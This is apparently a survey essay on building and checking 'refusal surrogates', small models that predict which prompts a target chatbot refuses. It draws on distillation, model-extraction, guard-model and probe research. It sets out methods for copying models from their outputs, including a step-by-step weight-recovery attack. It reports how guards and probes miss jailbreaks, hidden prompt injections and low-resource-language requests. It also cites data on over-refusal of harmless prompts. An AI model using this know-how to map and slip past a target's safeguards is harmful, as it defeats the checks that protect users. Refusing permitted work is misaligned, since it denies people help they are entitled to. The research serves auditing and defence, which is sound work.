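A larger network, ResNet-56, matched its teacher almost perfectly on training images altered only by simple flips and shifts. Agreement on the training data fell to 95% when it included 50,000 synthetic images, and to 60% when the images were altered with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes. Yet students trained on these heavily altered images agreed with their teachers on test images more often than some students that had matched their teachers better in training. More varied data contain more information about the teacher but are harder to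 fit.

To find out what would produce a match, Stanton and colleagues varied where the student's training began:

starting weights = λ · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

When λ was 0.25 or less, training settled on a solution that disagreed with the teacher on many images. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not improve agreement (77.1% on the test set, against 77.2% from a random start). Training can therefore find the matching solution when it starts nearby, but from further away it ends at a different one.

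Someone copying a closed chatbot has no access to its final weights. Even if the model is open, a small surrogate with a different design can't simply start from the model's weights, because the surrogate's layers have different shapes.

### Two copies of the same target

Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and graphics processors introduce small rounding differences. Jagielski and colleagues tested the effect of this randomness using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They assumed an unusually well-informed attacker who has the target's training images and knows exactly how its developers trained it. They made ten copies under each of four conditions and measured how often the copies agreed.

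| What the researchers held fixed | Test images | Adversarial images | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Order of the examples | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The networks classify about 90% of the test images correctly, so 93.4% agreement is little more than one would expect from two competent classifiers. Agreement was much lower on random inputs and adversarial images. Even with the starting weights and training order fixed, rounding differences alone kept agreement on test images below 94%. Agreement was easiest to achieve on typical examples of each kind of clothing.

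When two copies trained on the same answers disagree about an image, at least one of them differs from the target, and the training answers don't determine which. Jagielski and colleagues take about 93.4% as the highest fidelity such an attacker could reach. Strictly, the limit is somewhat higher, because one of two disagreeing copies may still match the target. If copies agree with each other on a share a of inputs, their average fidelity can be as high as (1 + a)/2, which is 96.7% for the test images and about 80% for random inputs. Their fidelity can also be much lower, since copies can agree with each other and both differ from the target.

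The same check works for language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines a consistency score that measures how often models give the same prediction when they are fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different random seeds. For a refusal surrogate, this requires no further queries to the target, because every copy can train on the same stored answers. If five surrogates split three to two on a prompt, the stored answers are not enough to determine whether the target would refuse it.

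### When the target can only refuse or answer

Two models agree more easily on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse a prompt, than on a choice among many categories. Two networks that both misclassify a CIFAR-100 photograph can still disagree, because there are 99 wrong categories, but two models that are both wrong about refusing a prompt must have made the same decision. High agreement on refusals is therefore weaker evidence of copying than the same figure would be on a task with 100 categories.

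Stanton and colleagues ran one experiment with two categories, which makes it their closest to a refusal surrogate. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the student again had the same design as its teacher. It agreed with a single teacher on 86.5% of test reviews, with a group of three on 89.8%, and with a group of five on 90.8%. Teachers and students were each right about 80% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 68% of reviews if their mistakes were independent. The students therefore shared many of their teachers' mistakes, though this could be partly because some reviews are hard for any classifier. Even with the same design and only two possible outputs, the students disagreed with their teachers on at least 9% of the reviews.

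Each refuse-or-answer label also gives the surrogate little information. It carries at most one bit, and only about 0.47 bits if the target refuses 10% of prompts, compared with about 6.6 bits for a label drawn from 100 equally common categories. The surrogate has less to learn, since it needs only one dividing line, but a set of 10,000 refusal labels contains much less information than a 100-category set of the same size.

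Soft labels also lose some of their advantage when there are only two outcomes. In image classification, a student can learn that dogs and wolves look alike from a teacher that gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "wolf" 0.25. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that replacing such probabilities with hard labels consistently reduced the benefit of distillation, especially with little data. With two outcomes, there are no other categories to compare, so a soft label conveys only the teacher's confidence. When Lee and colleagues distilled a guard model that classified content as safe or harmful, hard labels worked best. But they judged the student against independent labels, so their result does not show that hard labels produce a closer copy.

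### Better students are not always closer copies

To study how the amount of training data affects accuracy and fidelity, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained students in pairs, one on the teacher's outputs and the other on the true labels, and gave both the same fraction of the teacher's training data. On CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the data, the student trained on the teacher's outputs classified 61% of test images correctly, and the one trained on true labels 35%. With all the data, the figures were 77% and 74%.

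The distilled students gained most in accuracy where they also gained most in agreement with the teacher, although agreement always fell short of 100%. Stanton and colleagues had found cases where closer students were less accurate. The two findings are compatible because a student with little data makes many mistakes that a good teacher does not, so imitating the teacher improves both accuracy and agreement. Once the student is about as accurate as the teacher, closer imitation can mean copying the teacher's mistakes.

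In language models, the relationship between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance is weaker still. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled larger models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics and common-sense questions. Student and teacher agreed if they gave the same final answer. Agreement reached 94.5% on one set of simple arithmetic problems, but students that agreed more with their teachers did not generally score better. The correlation was not statistically significant on four of the six mathematics tests and all the common-sense tests, and it was negative on the other two mathematics tests (−0.63 and −0.37).

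The students also did not reliably reproduce the teachers' reasoning, and how closely they matched it was likewise unrelated to their scores. They still depended on the teachers' outputs, though. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's outputs, a half-billion-parameter student's mathematics score fell from 56% to 6%.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small "student" networks to imitate large "teacher" networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence by more than half on average. The students picked up some of the teacher's mistakes but lost many more of their own. On the jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher,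 distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's errors.

Most users of distillation don't want the student to inherit its teacher's mistakes, but a faithful refusal surrogate has to reproduce them. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows mathematically that a student can keep getting closer to its teacher after its error on the real task stops falling. A developer who stops training a refusal surrogate when its score on a harm benchmark levels off might therefore stop too early.

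### Small guards distilled from large ones

A guard model's verdict is more like a refusal than a photograph's label is, because some products use these verdicts to decide what to block. Two projects distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 into much smaller models. Both mainly report accuracy against independent harm labels rather than agreement with Llama Guard 3.

Lee and colleagues trained a student with 435 million parameters on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and replies with harm labels, and on 100,000 machine-written harmful instructions. They paired each instruction with a refusal, a harmful reply and an empty reply, and the teacher labelled every pair. The table gives F1 for detecting harm on four benchmarks.

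| Benchmark | Teacher (8 billion) | Student (435 million) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.736 |

The student scores slightly better than the teacher on average at about a quarter of the running cost, which is a good result for a guard. But it scored well below the teacher on one benchmark and well above it on two, so the two models must have given different verdicts on many items. One likely reason is that, on WildGuardMix, the training penalty gave the dataset's labels as much weight as the teacher's outputs. Size also mattered, as a version with 71 million parameters averaged only 0.644.

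One experiment by Lee and colleagues tests the student against the teacher. They trained a language model to write prompts that draw harmful replies from a chatbot, using the student, a small guard model, to score its attempts. The student's scores averaged 0.83 in training, and the teacher rated the finished prompts at 0.82. Two older hate-speech classifiers, used in place of the student, gave scores of 0.84 in training, but the teacher rated the resulting prompts at 0.00. The student therefore reproduces much of the teacher's classification of harm, even on prompts selected for scoring highly with the student. The experiment does not measure how often the student flags ordinary traffic that the teacher would pass, or passes traffic that the teacher would flag.

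The other project aimed to build safety classifiers that run on computers without a graphics processor. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had the teacher label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in seven categories of harm. The students intended for commercial use trained on about 75,000 of them. The researchers tested all the models on 6,361 other prompts, 600 of them harmless. They did not use the teacher's labels in this test, because the scores would then have measured agreement with the teacher.

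| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

These rates give little information about how often the models agreed. DistilBERT blocked 201 more harmful prompts and 33 more harmless ones than the teacher. The published counts are consistent with agreement on anywhere from 54% to 96% of the test prompts. Agreement was 96% if DistilBERT blocked everything the teacher blocked plus 234 more prompts, and 54% if the two models never misclassified the same prompt.

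A student can also come close to the teacher's F1 score and still be a poor copy. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, the teacher's F1 averaged over the seven categories was 0.556. The best student was the simplest, a logistic regression on words and character sequences, and it scored 0.529. But it blocked 25.2% of the harmless prompts, about five times the teacher's rate.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues also changed the training penalty in a way that moves the boundary. Two-thirds of their prompts were safe and some kinds of harm were rare, so mistakes on harmful examples counted for more. Suppose the weight on harmful examples is w, and the teacher flags a share p of the prompts that a student cannot tell apart. The average penalty for a score s is then

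−w · p · log s − (1 − p) · log(1 − s)

which is smallest at s = w · p / (w · p + 1 − p). Without weighting (w = 1), the best score is p. With w = 4, the score reaches one half when p is only 0.2, so the student flags prompts that the teacher would pass four times out of five.

The researchers set the weight w to the square root of the ratio of unflagged to flagged examples in each category, up to a maximum of 12. A student with about 4 million parameters blocked 49% of harmful prompts and 17% of harmless ones when trained with the weights, and 26% and 9% when trained without them. The weights brought its blocking rate closer to the teacher's on harmful prompts but moved it further away on harmless ones. Developers who want a good filter may accept that trade-off, but for a surrogate it would be safer to train without weights and then adjust the threshold using the target's own decisions.

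Measuring agreement with a guard model is not difficult. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains probes on a model's hidden states to predict Llama Guard 3's verdicts on that model's replies, and tests the probes against those verdicts. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what a student model has lost, and should not treat a retained benchmark score as sufficient evidence that distillation worked. It lists refusal behaviour among the properties that such a score can miss.

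### Where copying does work

Stanton and colleagues produced a nearly perfect copy on an easy task. They trained a small teacher network on 200 handwritten digits, and it misclassified about 15% of test digits. They then trained a student network of the same design on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough of these further images, the student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test digits. Because the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

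Jagielski and colleagues reached high agreement with far fewer queries by also using images that they never sent to the target. In their method, the copy predicts labels for these images and trains on its predictions. With 250 queries, it matched a classifier of house-number photographs on 96.4% of test images, while ordinary training on 4,000 queries reached 94.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, the figures were 88.8% and 87.4%. Someone building a refusal surrogate similarly has plenty of prompts but can send only a limited number to the target. However, the method relies partly on altering images without changing their category, whereas a small change in a prompt's wording can turn an answer into a refusal.

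In such experiments, a network can agree closely with the target without being trained on its answers. Jagielski and colleagues also copied a large classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. A network trained on the target's answers to 1.3 million images reached a fidelity of 96.2%, measured on the five most likely labels. The same network trained on the human labels for those images, with no queries to the target, reached 95.1%.

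For very small networks, Jagielski and colleagues worked out the target's weights from its outputs, without any training. Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, which changes the rate.

1. **Find the kinks.** Query the target at points along a line through the input space and locate each place where the slope changes. Each one belongs to a single hidden unit.
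2. **Compare the slopes.** Measure how the output changes on either side of a kink, in every input direction. The differences give that unit's incoming weights, apart from their overall scale and sign.
3. **Settle the signs.** Choose inputs that affect one hidden unit at a time, and see in which direction the unit switches on.
4. **Solve for the last layer.** Once the first layer is known, the remaining weights follow from a system of linear equations.

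The unknown scale does not matter, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. For digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, recovery took 150,000 to 600,000 queries, and the recovered network gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the two networks disagreed on two images. Larger networks accumulated numerical errors, which the researchers partly corrected by training a few of the recovered values. With this correction, fidelity reached 99.3% for a network with 400,000 parameters, after nearly 5 million queries.

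The method needs the target's raw output scores to about 16 significant digits, and rounding them or returning only the chosen label makes it fail. It also fails on deeper networks, where an attacker cannot easily tell which layer a kink belongs to or control what reaches the later layers. A chatbot has dozens of layers and returns text, and an outsider cannot move a prompt along a straight line, so copying its refusals from the outside requires training a surrogate on its answers.

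## When the prompts or the target change

Most of the agreement figures so far come from test prompts that resemble the training prompts and from an unchanged target. Neither condition is likely to last. The mix of familiar prompts can change, for example when a company opens an internal tool to the public. Users can start sending new kinds of prompt, such as prompts in another language. The developer can also update the target, changing which prompts it refuses. A calculation is often enough to adjust for a new mix, but the other two changes require new answers from the target.

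### A different mix of familiar prompts

Suppose a tester sorts prompts into groups and measures agreement in each group separately. If group k makes up a share wₖ of the prompts, and surrogate and target agree on a share aₖ of that group, then overall agreement is

A = w₁ · a₁ + w₂ · a₂ + w₃ · a₃ + …

In the hypothetical example below, the same surrogate faces everyday traffic and then an audit that concentrates on difficult prompts.

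| Prompt group | Agreement in the group | Share of everyday traffic | Share of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Clearly harmful | 97% | 8% | 20% |
| Borderline | 70% | 2% | 30% |
| Overall agreement | | **98.3%** | **89.9%** |

The surrogate disagrees with the target almost six times as often in the audit as in everyday traffic, although neither model has changed. Borderline prompts account for about a third of the disagreements in everyday traffic and nearly 90% in the audit.

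An auditor who knows each prompt group's new share can calculate the 89.9% figure from the old test without sending the target more prompts. But the old test may have contained very few prompts from the group that now matters most. In a test of 1,000 prompts with the everyday mix, only 20 are borderline, so the 70% figure for that group has a standard error of about 10 points, and the 89.9% figure has one of about 3 points. The calculation also assumes that the new borderline prompts are as hard for the surrogate as the old ones.

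Reweighting cannot help with a group that the test never sampled, because there is no aₖ to put in the formula. If such a group makes up 10% of the new traffic and the rest keeps the everyday mix, overall agreement could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. Similarly, in training, a developer can give a rare group more influence by increasing the weight of each of its examples, but only if the training set contains some.

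### Prompts from a new source

A surrogate can remain faithful in one region outside its training data but not in another. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict California house prices, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. Both models were trained only on the middle 80% of the data by income. Within that range, the surrogate explained about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. Outside that range, it did equally well on the richest tenth of the data but explained only 29% on the poorest tenth, and the original test would not have shown which end would be worse.

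For language models, the closest tests are of classifiers that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. These tests measure accuracy against harm labels, not fidelity to a target's refusals, and the two can differ a lot. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows the difference in 41,944 replies from seven open models. At least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and only 3.5% of those drew one from all seven. The paper concludes that a prompt's label does not indicate which model will fail. Tests against harm labels are still useful for refusal surrogates, which use similar inputs and training data and can develop the same flaws.

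In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails that a model processes for its user. Fomin trained linear probes to recognise the malicious prompts from a model's hidden states and tested them in two ways. In the usual test, the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. In the stricter one, Fomin trained the probes on 17 datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives the AUC for separating malicious prompts from harmless ones.

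| Model that supplies the hidden states | Familiar datasets | Datasets held out whole |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious–harmless pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The loss also varies greatly between datasets. On the six that came with their own test sets, excluding the dataset from training lowered the Llama probe's accuracy by 1 to 25 points. With the dataset held out, the probe detected 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. Probes on different models also failed on different datasets. On a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe detected 99% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. A good result on one held-out dataset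 is therefore weak evidence that a probe will do well on another.

Guard models have similar blind spots. Llama Guard flagged 97% of the plainly harmful requests in Fomin's collection, but only 29% of the jailbreaks and 27% of the injections hidden in other material. Its developers trained it to moderate conversations, so some of those attacks fall outside its purpose. But someone who checked its verdicts only on direct requests before using them to predict a chatbot's refusals would not know that it misses most of these attacks.

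### Shortcuts

A classifier can score well on familiar datasets by learning to recognise the dataset. Of the datasets Fomin used, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label a prompt harmless just because it reads like an email from the Enron archive. Fomin trained a second classifier to name a prompt's dataset from the Llama model's hidden states, and it was right 89% of the time. Dataset recognition cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap was still 12.5 points on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt.

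Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to reversing the drop. Removing those directions made the probe worse, probably because they also carry some information about harm.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what such probes learn by training each one on everyday instructions from one dataset and harmful questions from another. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets, but the probes detected only between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two datasets not used in training. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters did no better than those on much smaller models.

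A classifier that only counts words and short phrases nearly matched the probes on the familiar data, which suggested that wording might be enough to identify malicious requests. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly. Single words also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set that includes questions such as how to kill a Python process.

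A refusal surrogate trained on harmful requests and everyday chat, like the probe by Yin and colleagues, may learn that short commands beginning with "how to" lead to refusals. Some of these shortcuts could raise its fidelity, because targets also over-refuse prompts with alarming words, but only if the same words mislead both models.

The losses Fomin found are smaller than those in *False Sense of Security*, for at least two possible reasons. Fomin trained the probes on many datasets instead of two, which leaves fewer shortcuts that work on all of them. AUC also ignores the threshold. If a probe gives every prompt from a new source a low score, it will miss nearly all the harmful ones at its old threshold, but its AUC will stay high if it still ranks them above the harmless ones. In that case, a few labelled prompts from the new source would be enough to reset the threshold.

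In a more encouraging result, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, transferred relatively well to three datasets with different styles. Their precision was low on the new datasets, which the paper attributes mainly to different definitions of "harmful". A refusal surrogate would not have this problem, because the target model supplies the labels for every dataset.

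### Longer prompts and conversations

A classifier that handles a topic well can still fail just because the prompt is long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They made test prompts of up to about a million tokens by inserting such requests into large amounts of code. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The labels again show whether a request is harmful, not whether a model refused it.

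| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
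| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and the other 899,950 tokens of the prompt score −1. The average is −0.9994, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but there are so many ordinary tokens that they still outweigh the request. Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this problem, but a longer prompt then has more chances to cause a false alarm. One probe of that type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

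Training on long prompts recovered most of the lost performance but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The probe in the fourth row did nearly as well without long-prompt training, by averaging within short stretches and taking the highest average. Conversations were harder, and the linear probe missed 63% of the multi-turn attacks even though its training data included such conversations.

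A more basic problem is that a prompt-only surrogate can lack part of the input. BERT, which several refusal surrogates use, accepts at most 512 tokens, so it would not process most of a long document. A surrogate that receives only the user's latest message would likewise lack the earlier ones. But missing an attack is an error for a refusal surrogate only if the target refuses it. If the target also fails to detect a request buried in code and helps, the surrogate was right to predict an answer, and harm labels can't show how often that happens.

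### Languages in which the target refuses less

Language models often answer harmful requests in less common languages when they would refuse the same requests in English. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured refusals directly in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same prompts translated into 23 languages. They grouped the languages by how much text in each is available on the web. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

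| Harmful prompts refused | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they had neither stopped refusing altogether nor begun refusing at random. GPT-4o mini labelled the replies and matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 600. It mistook answers for refusals more often than the reverse, so the true refusal rates may be a little lower.

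One explanation would be that the models fail to recognise harm in these languages. To test it, Aziz and colleagues took the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages, averaged each group, and drew a direction v from the harmless average to the harmful one. For any prompt x with hidden state h(x), the harmfulness score is

s(x) = h(x) · v

This score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than in English, and fewer reached the range where the model refuses. Adding some of the direction v to the hidden states restored many of the refusals. Low-resource languages needed more of it, and even then the model still did not refuse some prompts.

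A surrogate that classifies prompts only by meaning cannot reproduce these differences between languages. If a developer translates every prompt into English first, or uses a multilingual representation that is nearly the same for a request in any language, the surrogate will make the same prediction for a request in English and in Swahili. If it predicts refusals for 87.9% of the harmful prompts in every language, and the target refuses only 43.9% of them in low-resource languages, the surrogate must be wrong on at least 44% of the harmful prompts in those languages. For Qwen the minimum is 57%. Capturing the prompt's meaning more accurately would not help, because the error comes from how the target itself processes prompts in different languages.

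The surrogate needs information about a prompt's language as well as its meaning, and it needs examples of the target's decisions in that language. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples were often enough to improve a threshold for detecting harm. A refusal surrogate needs a different threshold, because a probe reset to detect harm in Swahili as well as it does in English will flag many prompts that the target answers.

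### When the target is updated

An update to the large model can make a good surrogate wrong, even on prompts it saw in training. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's decision must have changed on at least 16% of the questions, so a perfect copy of the March version could have agreed with the June version on at most 84% of them.

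Recent models have changed just as much. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested models including three successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts came in sets of three, with each set describing the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or similarly restricted agent.

| Replies that refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
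|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless protein | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Dangerous pathogen | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Toxin or restricted agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the same decision on all 141 prompts, taking the majority of five replies to each prompt as the model's decision. Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. The version numbers don't indicate which update changed the refusals. A perfect surrogate for Opus 4.5 would also have matched 4.6 on every prompt, but it would have matched 4.7 on 118 of 141, or 84%. Its agreement with 4.7 on the 47 harmless-protein prompts would have been 55%, because 21 of the 23 changes were among them.

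Updates can also make models refuse less. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models on potentially harmful prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave slightly more. A developer therefore cannot correct an old surrogate by assuming that updates always shift refusal rates in the same direction.

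A model's refusals can change without a new version name. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked several models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no change, and GPT-5 showed no such rise. But each topic had at most ten pages, and each page received one request per round, so the rise represents only about four more refusals.

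Dai and colleagues checked another apparent change, on abortion, by sending GPT-4.1 individual pages 100 times each. It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", a control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. These repeats give good estimates of the refusal probability p(x) after the apparent change, but there were no similar repeats from before it to show how much p(x) had changed.

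The same model can also behave differently in different products. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement in all 15 attempts through its web interface, but gave it the same score every time through the API. The next release refused less often through the web interface. A surrogate trained on responses from one interface may therefore be inaccurate for the other from the start.

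A change in how the target words its refusals can look like a change in what it refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologise less in their refusals than before. A script that searches for "I'm sorry" will record fewer refusals after such an update, even if the target declines the same prompts. Before retraining a surrogate on new labels, its developer should have someone read a sample of the new replies.

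### Checking a surrogate before use

The basic check is to draw n prompts at random from wherever the surrogate will be used, send them to the current target, and count the disagreements. Suppose there are none. If the true disagreement rate were e, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent prompts would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

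since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no disagreements in 300 prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With 100 prompts the limit is 3%. One disagreement raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

If the target's replies to the same prompt vary, a tester may not get a long run without disagreement unless they use the majority decision over several replies to each prompt. But repeats do not count as extra prompts. In another part of their study, Weidener and colleagues sent 15 clearly dangerous prompts to each model five times, and several models refused all 75 times. They treat the 75 replies as independent and report a 95% interval for the refusal rate with a lower limit of 95.1%. If a model nearly always makes the same decision on the same prompt, the evidence is closer to 15 refusals out of 15, for which the rule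 above allows a rate as low as about 82%.

The 3/n limit also applies only to the average over the prompts sampled. A group of prompts that makes up 1% of traffic will contribute about three to a sample of 300, with a 5% chance of contributing none. If the group matters, the tester should sample it separately. An auditor who uses the surrogate to find refusals should also sample the prompts it flags, since precision can be low even when overall agreement is high.

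Sampling by group requires knowing which groups exist. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tried to find them by questioning the target. The target was Tulu 3, an open model whose refusal training data are public, so the forbidden topics were already known. Asking the model to list them recovered 77%, and an automated search that kept generating new topics recovered 83%. An early version of the search put each topic into a fixed question such as "What do you think of [topic]?" This found refusals about fraud and misinformation. It missed refusals that depended on the form of the request, such as questions about the model's personal preferences or requests with a part missing, and a check built from templates could miss them too.

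Liu and colleagues run a more formal, two-stage test before using a cheap model to explain an expensive one. They published it at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

1. **Screen the task.** For inputs on which the two models agree, measure how faithful the cheap model's explanation is to the expensive model (q_cheap) and how faithful the expensive model's own explanation is (q_own). Calculate d = q_cheap − 0.9 · q_own for each input. After each new input, compute a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. Accept the cheap model if the whole interval is above zero, reject it if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise continue, up to 50 inputs.
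2. **Screen each input.** Use the cheap model's explanation only if both models give the same prediction for that input.

Between 94% and 100% of the surrogate models that passed the screening were faithful enough, across three tasks and two explanation techniques. None of the tasks were about refusals. The screening accepted 76% to 80% of the faithful enough models with one technique and 96% to 97% with the other, and rejected the rest.

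The method does not carry over to refusal surrogates unchanged. The second stage sends every input to the large model. That saves queries when an explanation would otherwise take 1,000, but a surrogate that predicts refusals exists to avoid even that one query. The first stage could work if it measured agreement instead of the faithfulness of explanations, but the statistics would have to change. Suppose the tester requires 95% agreement and scores each prompt as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the first two prompts match, the scores do not vary, so the confidence interval shrinks to the single point 1 and the surrogate passes after two prompts. Under the 3/n rule, it would need about 60 matches in a row. Checking the interval after every prompt also gives a poor surrogate repeated chances to pass by luck, so the tester should fix the sample size in advance or use a test designed for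 repeated looks.

Liu and colleagues screen a task once, which protects against a poor choice of model but not against later updates. A tester can catch those by resending a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, as Dai and colleagues do. A randomly chosen set can easily miss updates that affect only narrow topics. If four of their 3,121 pages change from answered to refused, a random set of 300 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. A set with several prompts from each sensitive topic would be more likely to catch such a change. It should also include prompts that the target refuses only some of the time, because a small shift in the target's behaviour is most likely to change the decision on those.

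## Errors near the refusal boundary

A small error in the surrogate's score can reverse its prediction on a prompt the target refuses about half the time, but only a large error can do so on a prompt the target almost always refuses. Most disagreements should therefore lie close to the refusal boundary if the surrogate's errors are small, though this also depends on how "close" is defined.

### Measures of distance

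Text has no natural unit of distance, so researchers use several measures of how close a prompt is to the refusal boundary. The same prompt can be borderline by one measure but not by another.

The simplest substitute is the number of words that differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request for help embezzling from an employer with a request for help handling the employer's money honestly. The two requests open with the same words but differ greatly in harm. The paper also uses a series of five requests that keeps the wording as similar as possible while the intent gets worse. The first is about planning a monthly budget, and the second is about moving money between one's own accounts to avoid a fee.

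People can also rate how harmful a prompt is, but their ratings may not match what the target does. Gondil sorted requests into five levels of harm. The refusal rate was 0.3% at the middle level, "borderline", and 57% at the next, "likely harmful". The "borderline" requests were therefore nearly all clear cases when judged by refusal probability.

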